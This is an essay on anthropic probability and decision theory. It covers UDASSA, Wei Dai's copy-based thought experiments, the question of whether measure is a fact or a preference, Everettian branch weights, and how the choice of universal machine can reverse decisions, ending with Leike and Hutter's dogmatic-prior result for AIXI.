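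UDASSA also has no rule for which experience comes next. If somebody copies you today and copies your copy tomorrow, UDASSA doesn't determine whether you should assign a probability of 1/2 or 1/3 to ending up as the original. *Law without law*, a paper in the journal *Quantum*, develops a related theory that starts from such a rule. Its single postulate is that universal induction determines the chances of what an observer sees next.

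### What it was meant to solve

Two simpler rules were already available. Under the self-sampling assumption, which Bostrom developed, you should reason as if you were a random draw from the observers in your reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, you should favour a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers in your situation that it implies. The two rules give different answers for Sleeping Beauty's coin. If only her own wakings are in the reference class, self-sampling leaves the probability of heads at 1/2, because she was certain to have this experience either way. Self-indication puts it at 1/3, because tails produces twice as many wakings.

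In *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, Tomasik shares Dai's complaint about the choice of reference class and adds that reference classes don't correspond to anything physical. He finds that Radford Neal's alternative, which uses no reference class, works well in small finite cases but runs into problems in a sufficiently large multiverse.

Infinite populations are also a problem for self-indication. As Dai told Bostrom in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations* (1999), nobody can be equally likely to be each of infinitely many observers. UDASSA avoids this problem by giving less weight to observers far from any landmark, who take longer directions to find. The total weight stays finite even if the universe contains infinitely many copies of an observer. The same effect may help with Boltzmann brains, which form briefly by chance out of scattered matter, with false memories. They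 could vastly outnumber ordinary brains in a long-lasting universe, but if they are hard to locate, ordinary brains may still have most of the weight.

UDASSA also avoids a puzzle about when one mind becomes two. A mind could be running on a computer two atoms thick when someone slices the computer into two working ones, each one atom thick. If slicing creates a second mind, there should be a moment when it appears, but it is hard to say when. Under UDASSA, the thick computer has twice the weight of a thin one from the start, because each layer has its own set of directions leading to it. Slicing therefore doesn't change the total weight.

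The drawback is that the computer's thickness matters. If weight measures how much an experience counts, a simulated person should be indifferent between moving to a computer half as thick, which she wouldn't notice, and tossing a coin to decide whether the simulation ends.

### The die

Dai posted his case against UDASSA in September 2007 and later republished it in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. In his thought experiment, a mad scientist has scanned a man's brain, destroying it, and runs him as a computer simulation that he cannot escape. The scientist will throw a fair ten-sided die, numbered 0 to 9, and the prisoner must guess whether it shows 0. If he is right, the scientist will support his wife and children. If the die shows 0, the scientist makes 90 more copies of the prisoner before the guess. The simulations are identical and deterministic, so they all give the same answer.

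Dai treats the ten possible results as ten universes of equal measure. The prisoner has one instance in each of nine universes and 91 in the tenth.

| Guess | Universes in which the family gets support | Instances that guess correctly |
|---|---|---|
| "0" | 1 | 91 |
| "Not 0" | 9 | 9 |

Of the 100 instances, 91 are in the universe where the die shows 0. If the prisoner regards himself as a random draw from all 100, he should be 91 per cent confident that the die shows 0. Dai would still guess "not 0", because that guess supports his family in nine times as many universes as guessing "0" would. The number of copies makes no difference to the family, so he ignores it.

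He also explained that counting instances of oneself seems natural because nobody has yet copied a mind. Without the 90 copies, each of the ten universes would contain one instance, so the zero-universe would have one tenth of the instances and one tenth of the measure. A person could base her bets on either fraction without noticing that they represent different things.

### A probability of 0.91 and a guess of "not 0"

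One commenter on the republished post replied that 0.91 may still be correct, as long as the prisoner remembers that his family gets paid once per universe, not once per copy. Another commenter distinguished the prisoner's expectations from other people's. Most of the prisoner's measure is in the universe where the die shows 0, but only a tenth of his family's is, and his family will live with the result.

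The arithmetic supports them. Suppose support for the family is worth 100. If the prisoner multiplies this by his confidence in each guess, "0" scores 91 and "not 0" scores 9, which would lead him to the wrong guess. But when the die shows 0, 91 instances together produce one payment, so each accounts for only 1/91 of it. Guessing "0" then scores 0.91 × 100/91 = 1, and guessing "not 0" scores 0.09 × 100 = 9. This gives Dai's ratio of one to nine without changing the probability of 0.91.

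So the case shows that it is a mistake to multiply the probability by the full value of a prize that many instances produce together. It doesn't show that the probability is wrong, but the probability contributes nothing to the decision, because the number of copies, 91, cancels out of the calculation when the copies share the credit.

The copies matter again if they receive the prize themselves. Suppose every instance that guesses correctly gets an hour of music. Guessing "0" produces 91 hours in one universe, and guessing "not 0" produces one hour in each of nine others. If identical hours add up, he should guess "0". If he thinks 91 identical hours in one universe are worth no more than one, he should guess "not 0".

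### Do copies add any weight?

A third commenter doubted that the universal distribution gives 0.91. A program that outputs one copy's experience must specify which copy to read. With 90 copies, this takes log₂(90), or about 6.5, extra bits, which divides the program's weight by 90. By this commenter's reckoning, the probability of 0 stays at about 0.1.

Whether that is right depends on how the program finds an instance. Give each universe a weight of one tenth, and let a lone prisoner have the whole weight of his universe. Three ways of finding the prisoner in the zero-universe give three different answers:

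| How the program finds an instance | Total weight where the die shows 0 | Total weight elsewhere | Probability of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It finds the group, then picks one of the 91 | 1/10 | 9/10 | 0.10 |
| It finds the original directly, but needs 6.5 more bits for each copy | 2/10 | 9/10 | 0.18 |
| It uses coordinates in space and time, equally long for all 91 | 91/10 | 9/10 | 0.91 |

The last method treats each copy much as it would treat a lone prisoner. Even a lone prisoner needs coordinates that distinguish his computer from everything else in the universe, and the coordinates of a computer on the next shelf are about as long. In his summary, Finney held that "copies count, even exact copies", because the more copies of something exist, the more programs output it.

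The wiki page describes the same ambiguity in Sleeping Beauty. If all three possible wakings need equally long programs, heads has probability 1/3. If a program uses one bit for the coin and, after tails, another for the day, heads has probability 1/2. The page also suggests that UDASSA may give no answer here, because identical experiences correspond to a single string. The universal distribution gives that string one total weight, and nothing in the theory divides the total between heads and tails.

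Nobody can calculate the answer, because nobody knows the shortest program that picks out a human experience. The answer also depends on the reference machine. Finney noted in *Re: Qualia and the Galactic Loony Bin* (1999) that, for any given string, one can choose a machine on which that string has a very short program.

Directions of unequal length can also lead copies to accept bets that lose them money overall. Suppose two copies of a person wake in identical rooms, and the directions to room 1 are one bit shorter. Room 1 then has twice the weight of room 2, so each copy should be two-thirds confident that she is in room 1. Someone offers both of them a bet that pays $40 in room 1 and costs $60 in room 2. Each values it at 2/3 × 40 − 1/3 × 60, a gain of about $7, and accepts. Together they lose $20. The bet makes sense for someone who cares twice as much about the copy in room 1, but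 it is hard to see why shorter directions should make anyone care more about her.

The prisoner's best guess is the same on every row of the table, because none of these methods changes how many universes contain a supported family. However, if the first row is correct, UDASSA never gave him a probability of 0.91, and the example shows no conflict between sampling and choosing. Dai needs a kind of copying that increases measure to produce that conflict. The commenter who distinguished the prisoner's expectations from his family's thought exact copies might not increase measure, but assumed for the sake of argument that these did.

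### Four copies and a digit of pi

Dai had already challenged the sampling approach with another copying case in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect* (2002). Four copies of a person, A1, A2, B1 and B2, must each guess the millionth binary digit of pi. A1 and A2 see the correct digit on a screen, while B1 and B2 see the incorrect one, and no copy can tell which pair she belongs to. A correct guess gives A1, B1 or B2 a very pleasant experience, but gives A2 a slightly less pleasant one. The experimenters immediately halt anyone who guesses wrong, and halt everyone else at the end.

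The copies reason alike, so they all follow the same strategy. If they repeat the digit they see, A1 and A2 are right, which produces one very pleasant experience and one slightly less pleasant one. If they give the opposite digit, B1 and B2 are right, which produces the very pleasant experience twice.

Suppose the better experience is worth 10 and the other 9. Under self-sampling, a copy has a one-quarter chance of being each of the four. Repeating the digit scores 1/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 9, or 4.75, and giving the opposite scores 1/2 × 10, or 5. Self-sampling therefore seems to make giving the opposite the only rational strategy. Dai objected that a person might reasonably prefer her copies to have two different experiences, even if one was slightly worse.

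Russell Standish, another member of the list, answered that variety benefits only someone who keeps the first experience while having the second. On 15 June, Dai added that the prizes don't have to be experiences. Suppose the copies play on behalf of the original person, and the prizes are a television instead of the better experience and a stereo instead of the worse one. The original prefers a television to a stereo, but would rather have one of each than two televisions. Under the self-sampling calculation, the strategy that wins two televisions still comes out best. This example avoids the question of whether the experiences of separate copies must be added together, because one person receives both prizes.

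Three days later, Finney argued that the preference for variety is irrational, at least for experiences. In a single universe, nobody should prefer an even chance of a better or a worse experience to the certainty of the better one. He thought the same should hold when a universe splits in two and both results occur, since the people inside it may be unable to tell the difference. He thought the same of copying a person instead of a universe. Someone who has eaten nineteen apples values a twentieth less than the first, but twenty people in twenty universes can each enjoy a first apple.

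Dai replied on 27 June that people can learn from theory what happens in branches they cannot observe, and that this can be enough to change what they value in their own branch. In a postscript, he withdrew his claim that the self-sampling assumption is incorrect. He thought he had misused it, and left the explanation for another message. His mistake was probably to credit each copy with only her own prize. If all four copies guess the same way, repeating the digit wins a television and a stereo whichever copy she is. She has a one-quarter chance of being each copy, but the pair of prizes is the same in every case. The decision therefore depends only on which pair the original prefers, and self-sampling is compatible with either strategy.

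### Bets in place of beliefs

Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory leaves out the probabilities. The wiki page summarises his approach as asking what Sleeping Beauty should pay for a ticket, which requires a utility function as well as a bet. Suppose that at each waking she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. At a price of p, she loses p on heads and gains 1 − p at each of two wakings on tails. If she cares about the total, she breaks even when p equals 2 × (1 − p), so she should pay up to 67 cents. If she cares about the average per waking, she breaks even when p equals 1 − p, so she should pay up to 50 cents.

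Someone who believed the self-indication assumption would consider 67 cents a fair price, while someone who believed the self-sampling assumption would say 50 cents. People who seem to disagree about the probability of tails may therefore disagree only about whether two wins are worth twice as much as one.

Bostrom's case of the presumptuous philosopher, an objection to self-indication, uses much larger numbers. Two theories of physics fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. Before physicists run an experiment to decide between them, a philosopher who accepts self-indication tells them it is unnecessary, because the larger theory is already a trillion times more likely. Even if the experiment favoured the smaller theory by a million to one, he would still think the larger theory a million times more likely.

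Dai wrote about this case in August 2002 and again in September 2009, three weeks after he announced UDT. UDT replaces the philosopher's belief with a bet. Suppose universes of both kinds exist and have equal weight, and the larger one contains a trillion instances of the philosopher for every one in the smaller. Each instance may accept a bet that wins $1 in the larger universe and loses some amount in the smaller.

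If he wants the greatest total winnings, he should risk up to a trillion dollars, just as he would if he gave the larger theory odds of a trillion to one. If he cares about the average result per instance in each universe, he should risk no more than a dollar. The same limit applies if there is only one payment per universe, however many instances bet in it, because the extra instances then earn nothing more.

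The title of Dai's 2009 post pairs the philosopher with "Torture vs. Dust", a puzzle about whether torturing one person is worse than putting a speck of dust in the eye of each of an enormous number of people. Both cases depend on whether tiny amounts keep adding up across a vast population. Someone who thinks they don't can refuse the philosopher's most reckless bets without disputing his probabilities.

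UDASSA limits the philosopher's confidence differently. The extra observers need longer and longer directions to locate them, so each further group adds less weight to the larger universe. This works only if the directions lengthen quickly. If most of the trillion have directions about as short as everyone else's, the philosopher's near-certainty returns. Otherwise, people with identical experiences have very unequal weights.

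### From instances to outcomes

When the prisoner weighs outcomes, he no longer needs to identify himself with one of the 100 instances. They all produce the result together, so he can compare the results directly. Copies affect the comparison only when he cares about what happens to them, as with the hours of music. Since he isn't treating himself as randomly selected, there need not be objective weights for the selection. Dai concluded that the weights can instead express how much the prisoner cares about each outcome.

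The method can't answer one of the prisoner's questions. Suppose there is no game, and he wonders what the die shows while he waits for the scientist to tell him. His choices affect nothing, so there are no outcomes to weigh, and the method gives him no probability. A defender of UDASSA can at least offer him one, even if its value depends on how programs locate his brain.

Dai had already argued in *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?* (1999), written a week after he proposed the theory, that the premise of being a random selection cannot support new conclusions, because you already know who you are. The premise can only help explain why you are that person. Finney had asked why, if he was a random selection, he was so much richer and better educated than most people. Dai answered that Finney was at least less unusual than a mind that forms briefly out of bouncing air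 molecules, and that having no explanation would not be so bad.

The prisoner still needs weights for the outcomes. "Not 0" is the better guess as long as the universe where the die shows 0 has less than half the total weight. A fair die suggests a tenth, but if all ten universes exist and nobody is sampling from them, it is less clear why choosing a different weight would be wrong.

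## A bet across two universes: measure as fact or as preference

Nearly six years before he published the prisoner's case, Dai had asked whether anything makes one set of weights correct. In *relevance of the real measure* (2001), a message to the everything-list, he supposed that only two universes are logically possible, A with a measure of 0.9 and B with a measure of 0.1. Both are deterministic, and their histories are identical until a time T, when an experiment gives the result "a" in A and "b" in B. Before T, you may bet $10 at even odds that the result will be "a", so you would gain $10 in A and lose $10 in B.

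The standard calculation is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10, an expected gain of $8, so you should take the bet. Dai pointed out that this assumes you care about universes in proportion to their measure. Someone who cares only about B counts only the $10 loss and refuses. Her refusal is consistent with everything she believes, including that A has nine times the measure of B and what the bet pays in each universe.

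He then changed the measures to 1 and 0, so that only A is real. He thought a person could still rationally refuse the bet, because B would have "some sort of platonic existence" and she could care more about what happens there. He and Schmidhuber had been arguing about whether the speed prior or some other distribution was the real measure, and he now wondered what the argument was for. If people's goals can be independent of the real measure, finding out what it is need not affect anything they do.

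### Finney's objection

Finney replied the next day that the theory that all universes exist needs a rule connecting those universes to experience, in addition to a measure for each one. Under this rule, if some physical system matches your present state of mind, your chance of experiencing what happens to that system next is proportional to its measure. Without the rule, Finney thought, the theory could not explain anything people observe.

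He compared the bettor who cares only about B to someone in a single universe who faces a 90 per cent chance of "a" but cares only about what happens if the result is "b". He wrote that betting on "b" would be "rational in a certain sense" but would turn out badly in practice.

Dai answered that natural selection makes the two cases different. In a single universe, a person who staked $10 on the 10 per cent outcome every day would lose an average of $8 a day, and evolution would eliminate people like her. With two universes, she does badly in A but well in B, the one she cares about, while Finney would do the reverse. Finney accepted some symmetry but thought measure broke it, because each of us is more likely to encounter the high-measure worlds. Dai replied that people care about things they will never observe, such as the effects of their wills.

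Natural selection can't settle this bet. The two universes share every event before T, including their evolutionary history, so any attitude to A and B that evolved in one also evolved in the other.

They also disagreed about what goals should be about. Dai thought that if only subjective experience mattered, everyone would endlessly re-run simulations of their favourite experiences. He concluded that goals should be about external reality, and it was unclear to him why such a goal had to follow the measure. Finney was less troubled by the re-runs. He said they might leave people exposed to unexpected threats, but nobody could rule out in advance that they were the best choice.

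Finney offered his own thought experiment, in which we simulate two worlds with conscious inhabitants. Labelling one world 0.9 and the other 0.1 would make no difference to the people inside. Running the first world nine times as often might plausibly make the inhabitants more likely to experience it, but Finney thought this needed assumptions as arbitrary as simply requiring measure to behave like probability. Dai replied that the inhabitants wouldn't notice the extra runs either, and had no obvious reason to care nine times as much about a world because somebody had run it nine times as often.

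Dai proposed dropping the objective measure. In his view, all possible universes exist, and a measure is the part of a person's utility function that specifies how much she cares about each one. That makes it "an arbitrary and subjective choice". Finney had demanded predictions, but Dai thought that a prediction without a decision theory was also just a number attached to a statement.

### Trading weight against value

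A bet reveals only the product of a universe's weight and the value of what happens there. The three agents below assign different weights and values but all accept the bet.

| Agent | Weight of A | Value of $10 in A | Weight of B | Value of $10 in B | Score for the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| Second | 0.5 | 18 | 0.5 | 2 | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| Third | 0.1 | 90 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 9 − 1 = 8 |

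They would also agree about every other bet between A and B. If value rises in step with money, a dollar in A adds 0.9 to each agent's score and a dollar in B adds 0.1. In general, one can multiply a universe's weight by any positive number k and divide all the utilities in that universe by k:

weight × utility = (k × weight) × (utility ÷ k)

The number k can differ between universes. If the new weights don't sum to one, dividing each by their total fixes this without changing any choice.

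The exchange fails when a weight is zero, because zero times any finite utility is still zero. If someone refuses the bet when B has a measure of 0, she can't be multiplying that measure by an unusually strong concern for B, so she must be leaving the measure out of her calculation.

A theorem by Leonard Savage seems to show that choices do reveal a single set of probabilities. As Huw Price explains in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008), if an agent's preferences satisfy certain rationality constraints, she acts as if she were maximising expected utility, and only one probability measure fits her choices. But Savage's utilities belong to consequences alone, so a gain of $10 has to be worth the same in every state of the world. Of the three agents in the table, only the first meets this condition.

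One could insist on the condition here, since the people in A and B are exact duplicates until T and it is natural to value their money equally. All the differences between the universes would then go into the weights. This is a tidy way to write down an agent's preferences, but it leaves open whether the weights describe the universes or the agent.

### Four readings of the weights

Dai returned to the question in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), where he compared four interpretations and found something arbitrary in each.

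| What exists | What a weight of 0.9 for A would mean | Dai's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One universe | Confidence that A is the real one | It seems arbitrary which universe gets to be real |
| All universes | Confidence that one is in A | Before any observation there is no reason to favour A, but the weights can't all be equal |
| All universes, some more real than others | How real A is | It seems arbitrary which ones are more real |
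| All universes | How much one cares about A | It seems arbitrary which ones to care about |

Any specific set of weights contains information, if only about which reference machine produced it, even though the weights are supposed to represent total ignorance before the agent has observed anything. One could reply that evolution has built useful information into our genes. Dai answered that we can trust those inherited expectations only if evolution works roughly like a Bayesian learner, which also has to start from some set of weights.

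He leaned towards treating measure as a matter of caring, because people are "allowed" to have arbitrary values. He admitted that this might only add another hard problem to those already labelled "values", and that it might never be solved.

Others still treat measure as a fact. *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes each of us as a random draw from all possible conscious beings, weighted toward those in simpler universes. On this view, every mathematical object exists, but "simpler ones exist more".

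Caring by simplicity can look unfair, since it gives people less weight if the laws of their universe take longer to write down. The same weights also follow from caring equally about every infinite string of bits that could be the reference machine's input tape. People in a simpler universe then matter more in total because a larger share of the tapes produces them. However, that "share" is itself a measure. Each universe is produced by infinitely many tapes, so anyone who says that one universe has a larger share has already decided how to weigh the tapes.

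A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked why, if weights are preferences, we shouldn't care only about universes where everything goes well for us. One reply was that we don't have that preference. If someone proved to you that every possible world is real, and you still wouldn't put all your money into lottery tickets, you must also care about the worlds in which the tickets lose.

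### Caring only about one's own universe

If weights are preferences, a person might care only about her own universe. She can accept that the others exist and still give them a weight of zero.

Before T, the bettor can't act on this preference, because she has an instance in each universe and both have the same evidence. "My universe" means A for one and B for the other, so she still needs weights for the universes that fit what she has seen. After T, one instance sees "a" and the other sees "b", so each can tell which universe is hers.

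The preference then has a different drawback. Someone who expects to face counterfactual mugging, where Omega rewards people who would have paid had the coin landed the other way, wants her later self to hand over the $100, but a later self who cares only about her own universe will refuse. She could also care partly about the other universe. Suppose she values a dollar there at a fraction d of a dollar in her own, and a fair coin gives the two universes equal weight. Paying costs her $100 and brings a benefit worth $10,000 × d, so she should pay if d is more than 1/100. If the prize were only $101, d would have to be more than about 0.99.

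This gives her a reason to arrange in advance for her later self to care about both universes. It doesn't show that her later self would be mistaken to refuse, because by then she cares about only one universe, and paying would make it worse.

The opposite attitude raises a problem for the view that probability is just caring. Another commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* imagined an altruist who sees a coin land tails and is almost certain that it landed tails in her own universe, but still cares as much as before about the people in the heads-universes. The commenter suggested that a probability combines how much she cares about a world with how far she can influence it. What she does after seeing tails usually has no effect in the heads-universes, so she can leave them out of her calculations and still care about the people there.

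### Why our universe looks orderly

Our universe has followed regular laws for as long as anyone has checked. But we can add an exception to the program for a lawful universe, such as an instruction to turn the sky green tomorrow. There are infinitely many possible exceptions, and the people in all these universes have had the same history so far. If all these universes exist and none has more measure than another, it is hard to see why anyone should expect a blue sky tomorrow, or why order has lasted until today.

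*Existence, consciousness, and ethics* raises this objection to the mathematical-universe view, arguing that the view, unless modified, leads to "complete chaos" for observers. In a comment reproduced in *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*, the philosopher Nevin Climenhaga objects that the view predicts most observers are Boltzmann brains, whose orderly memories are false.

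Someone who believes in an objective measure can answer by comparing the weights of universes with and without exceptions. Suppose the lawful program is 1,000 bits long. A program with an exception needs those 1,000 bits, perhaps ten more to mark that an exception follows, and then the bits that describe it. If no description is the beginning of another, the weights of all the descriptions add up to at most 1, as the weights of programs do. All the universes with such exceptions together then have at most 1/1,024 of the weight of the lawful one. If people's experiences follow the measure, they should expect the order to continue.

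An agent who merely *cares* about universes in proportion to these weights will make the same plans. She cares at least 1,024 times as much about the lawful universe as about all the exceptions together, so she prepares for a blue sky. If someone asks why the world is orderly, she can reply that order is surprising only if chaos was more likely. She denies that there is an objective measure, and without one neither was likely or unlikely, since both kinds of universe exist and have people in them.

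The caring view is a good account of how an agent should act, but it leaves out part of what people normally mean by expecting. Suppose a woman cares only about universes in which the sky turns green tomorrow, and bets her house that it will. In the lawful universe, she wakes to a blue sky and loses the house. Finney would say that she was wrong about what she was likely to see. On the caring view, she made no mistake, because she gave up the house in a universe she didn't care about in order to win in others, but few people in her position would find that convincing.

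Past experience can't decide between the two views. One commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* remembered trying wishful thinking when younger and finding that it always failed, but people in a universe where wishes start to work tomorrow have exactly the same memories.

The objective explanation also has a drawback, because it needs the additional rule that people are more likely to find themselves where the measure is high. Finney required this rule because the theory would make no predictions without it, but he did not derive it from anything else. The choice is therefore between leaving order unexplained and explaining it with a rule that has no independent support.

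### The same dispute in quantum mechanics

Physicists and philosophers have a similar argument about a smaller collection of worlds. According to the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every possible result of a quantum measurement occurs, each in its own branch. Each branch has a weight, which is the square of a number called its amplitude. Physicists normally treat this weight as the result's probability, following the Born rule. Critics ask what a probability could mean if every result is certain to occur.

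Deutsch answered in 1999 by adapting Savage's theorem. He replaced Savage's possible states of the world with branches that will all exist, and took the consequences to be what happens to the agent's copies in each branch. He argued that a rational agent must give the branches exactly their Born weights.

David Wallace (2005) gives the core of this argument with very little physics in *Three kinds of branching universe*, an unpublished paper that he warns readers not to assume he still agrees with. A particle is about to decay in one branch and stay intact in the other. An agent can bet on either outcome, and wins $1,000 in the branch where it occurs. The bet pays out within a millisecond of the decay, through a process that also erases every trace of which bet she took and whether the particle decayed. Whichever bet she takes, she ends up with the money in one branch and without it in the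 other, and the two bets lead to physically identical futures. If she cares only about having money to spend later, she has no reason to prefer either bet, so she must weigh the branches equally. The argument doesn't depend on the erasure, because she never cared about the information it removes.

This argument requires branches to have physical weights. If they had none and the decay branch immediately split into two, the agent should, by the same reasoning, weigh the three final branches equally, giving the decay two thirds. But if she doesn't care about splitting as such, the decay should still count for half. Quantum weights remove the contradiction. The decay branch's weight of 1/2 splits into 1/4 and 1/4, so a future with the money in a quarter-weight branch differs physically from one with the money in the half-weight branch. After comparing three models, Wallace concluded that a probability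 rule can be derived only where branches emerge somewhat imprecisely from an underlying physical reality, as they do in quantum mechanics.

The argument also depends on the agent being indifferent to splitting, but some people might prefer to have as many successors as possible. Wallace replied that nobody could act on that preference, because doing so would require tracking microscopic events for the lifetime of the universe. He compared it to wanting to date someone with a prime number of atoms in their body. A person who claimed to want this would have to choose partners on other grounds, which would arguably be her real desires.

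The philosopher Hilary Greaves called the weights a "caring measure". On her account, an agent who knows that every branch will exist isn't uncertain about which result will occur, and a branch's weight is how much the agent should care about what happens in it. Dai had proposed something similar three years before Greaves's 2004 paper, but he let people choose their own measure. Greaves argues that there is no realistic alternative to the Born weights.

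Price doubts that rationality can require this. He argues that an agent can have preferences about anything real, so if all the branches are real, she can have preferences about how they fare as a group. Maximising a weighted sum is only one such preference. He imagines losing a leg to a shark. The hospital offers him a new one, but he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the copy's remaining leg, so the copy will wake up with none. Hearing that the copy is in a branch with very low weight would not comfort him.

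Price says that in a single universe we can ignore an unlikely victim because we are confident the victim won't exist. Greaves needs a measure that justifies ignoring someone to the same degree even when that person certainly exists, and Price thinks nobody has explained how a branch weight could do that. One of his alternatives is a rule against knowingly letting anyone fall below some minimum, at least for the sake of modest gains to others. If the loser in universe B would lose a leg instead of $10, this rule would forbid the bet however small B's measure was, while a weighted sum would allow it once the measure was small enough.

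Greaves replied that all the people in the branches are the agent herself, so the problem is closer to ordinary prudence than to sharing goods fairly among different people. Price answered that decision theory has never required agents to care about their own futures in particular. A parent can choose for the sake of seven children, and a fair-minded parent would choose the same way if she learned that she would be reincarnated as one of them.

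Another defence is that ordinary probability is just as mysterious. David Papineau observed that people want good results, not probable ones, and that philosophers have no agreed explanation of why we should act on what is probable. If so, believers in many worlds are no worse off when they stipulate that the Born weights should guide choices. Price compares probabilities to a map that shows where to find water. A thirsty person needs no further reason to follow the map, because finding water is what it is for. Probabilities, similarly, are for choosing when one doesn't know what will happen. He thinks believers in many worlds still have to show that they face anything like that uncertainty.

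### Weights that physics does not supply

These criticisms support Dai's view that no measure compels an agent to care in proportion to it. But both sides of the quantum debate agree on the numbers. Amplitudes are part of quantum theory, and experimenters can compare the Born weights with the frequencies they record. The two sides disagree about why these numbers should guide anyone's choices. A list of all programs comes with no amplitudes, so on the all-computations view the numbers themselves are also in dispute.

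Deutsch's argument doesn't extend to separate universes either. It depends on a physical process that can make two possible futures identical, whichever branch contains the money. Nothing that happens inside a universe can erase the fact that one program rather than another runs it.

One commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* drew the same boundary, writing that there was an explanation of how to weigh worlds within quantum mechanics, but that nobody seemed even to have attempted one for weighing quantum worlds against others. The gap can change a decision. Suppose program P runs a quantum universe in which the experiment gives "a" in a branch of weight 0.9 and "b" in a branch of weight 0.1. Program Q runs a universe without quantum mechanics, where the result is always "b". The bettor has an instance in each, and neither can tell which program runs its universe. If the programs have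 weights p and q, the score for betting $10 on "a" is

10 × (0.9p − 0.1p − q) = 10 × (0.8p − q)

She should accept only if q is less than 0.8 times p. The 0.9 and the 0.1 come from physics, but p and q don't. One of her instances might learn from an experiment which program it is in, but not how much weight each program should have. Under the universal distribution, the weights depend on the lengths of the two programs, which depend on the choice of reference machine.

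## One choice under two universal machines

A change of reference machine can reverse a decision, as in this example with invented numbers. Two universes, p and q, each contain an instance of the same agent, and a certain act gains 1 unit of value in p but loses 10 in q. On universal machine U, the shortest program for p has 100 bits and the shortest for q has 110. On universal machine V, the lengths are 115 and 105 bits.

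| Machine | Weight of p | Weight of q | Score for the act, in units of the smaller weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹¹⁰ | 1,024 × 1 − 1 × 10 = 1,014 |
| V | 2⁻¹¹⁵ | 2⁻¹⁰⁵ | 1 × 1 − 1,024 × 10 = −10,239 |

An agent who weighs universes by U should perform the act, and one who weighs them by V should refuse. The two agents agree about which universes exist and what the act does in each, and both give shorter programs more weight.

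### How far two machines can disagree

The invariance theorem limits how much U and V can differ. U is universal, so it can run any program for V after reading an interpreter, a program that makes it simulate V. If the interpreter has c bits, anything with an n-bit program on V has a program of at most n + c bits on U. Likewise, V can run U's programs after reading an interpreter of d bits. The length of a universe's shortest program therefore differs between the two machines by at most the larger of c and d, however complicated the universe is.

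Since each extra bit halves a weight, moving from V to U divides a universe's weight by at most 2ᶜ, and moving back divides it by at most 2ᵈ. The comparison between p and q changes most when one of them loses as much weight as it can and the other gains as much as it can. So the ratio of their weights can change by a factor of at most

2^(c + d)

In the illustration, the ratio goes from 1,024 on U to 1/1,024 on V, a change by a factor of 2²⁰. Two interpreters, of 5 and 15 bits, would be enough to allow this. An interpreter for one everyday programming language written in another takes thousands of bits, so the theorem permits far larger reversals. In *Complexity of (Universal) Turing Machines*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Zenil-Chavez (2008) reported that these constants vary so widely between programming languages that they matter greatly in practice.

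The factor has no upper limit if we can choose the machine. The physicist Markus Müller gives an example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. If we toss a coin a million times and record the results as a string s, then s almost certainly has no short program on an ordinary machine, so its weight is about 2^(−1,000,000). But we can build a machine that prints s if the first bit of its input is 0, and otherwise ignores that bit and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The new machine is still universal, and every old program becomes only one bit longer, but s has more than half of the total weight.

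The same construction can reverse nearly any decision. A machine that runs q on reading a 0, and passes everything else to U, gives q at least half of the weight, which makes the act in the illustration a very bad choice. If half is not enough, a longer code for everything else increases q's share. So if the stakes in each universe are bounded, any act that does good in one universe and harm in another is right on some universal machines and wrong on others.

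### Why forecasters can ignore the constant

The choice of machine matters much less to someone who only wants to predict. Suppose a predictor keeps every program that fits the data so far and always guesses whichever bit the programs with more total weight output next. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. If a 100-bit program generates the true sequence, that program starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and is never eliminated. The predictor can therefore make at most 100 mistakes, because a 101st would leave less weight than that program has by itself.

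On a machine where the same program takes 115 bits, the limit is 115 mistakes. Over a million predictions, 15 more mistakes hardly matter. Leike and Hutter (2015) conclude in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that prediction works with any universal machine in this sense. The guarantee is only for the long run, because if the shortest program has more than m bits, the predictor could get all of its first m guesses wrong.

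The guarantee also depends on discarding programs, which an updateless agent does not do. This often makes no difference. Suppose the sky is blue in p and red in q, and the agent must decide what to do under a blue sky. If the act affects only p, an agent using U and an agent using V will both take the gain of 1.

But suppose somebody in q predicts what the agent would do under a blue sky, and charges it 10 if it would act. An updateless agent counts that loss even when it sees blue, so it again refuses on V and accepts on U. Evidence can't end this disagreement, because the updateless agent keeps its original weights for choices like this one, even after a lifetime of blue skies. For an updating agent, twenty bits of evidence for p would change the ratio of the weights by a factor of 2²⁰, as much as switching from V to U. The predictor's guarantee therefore covers an updateless agent's ordinary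 forecasts, but not the choices the theory was designed for.

### Agents who never test their fears

Once an agent has to act as well as predict, updating isn't enough to remove the dependence on the universal machine either. Hutter's AIXI, the ideal agent that relies on the universal distribution, updates and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) called AIXI "completely and essentially uniquely defined", in contrast to Bayesian statistics, which leaves the choice of starting weights open. In 2015, Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI's behaviour can depend drastically on which universal machine is used.

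Their main construction starts with any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, such as "do nothing". An environment behaves normally as long as the agent obeys the rule, but once the agent disobeys, it never gives reward again, an outcome they call "hell". Some universal machine gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and all the usual possibilities a combined weight of ε/2, where ε can be as small as one likes.

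If ε is 0.01 and rewards run from 0 to 1, the threatening environment has about 99 per cent of the weight. Disobeying can earn at most about 0.0099 on average, so the agent obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obedience. It never finds out whether the threat is real, because the threatening environment looks identical to a normal one until the agent disobeys. Leike and Hutter call these weights a dogmatic prior.

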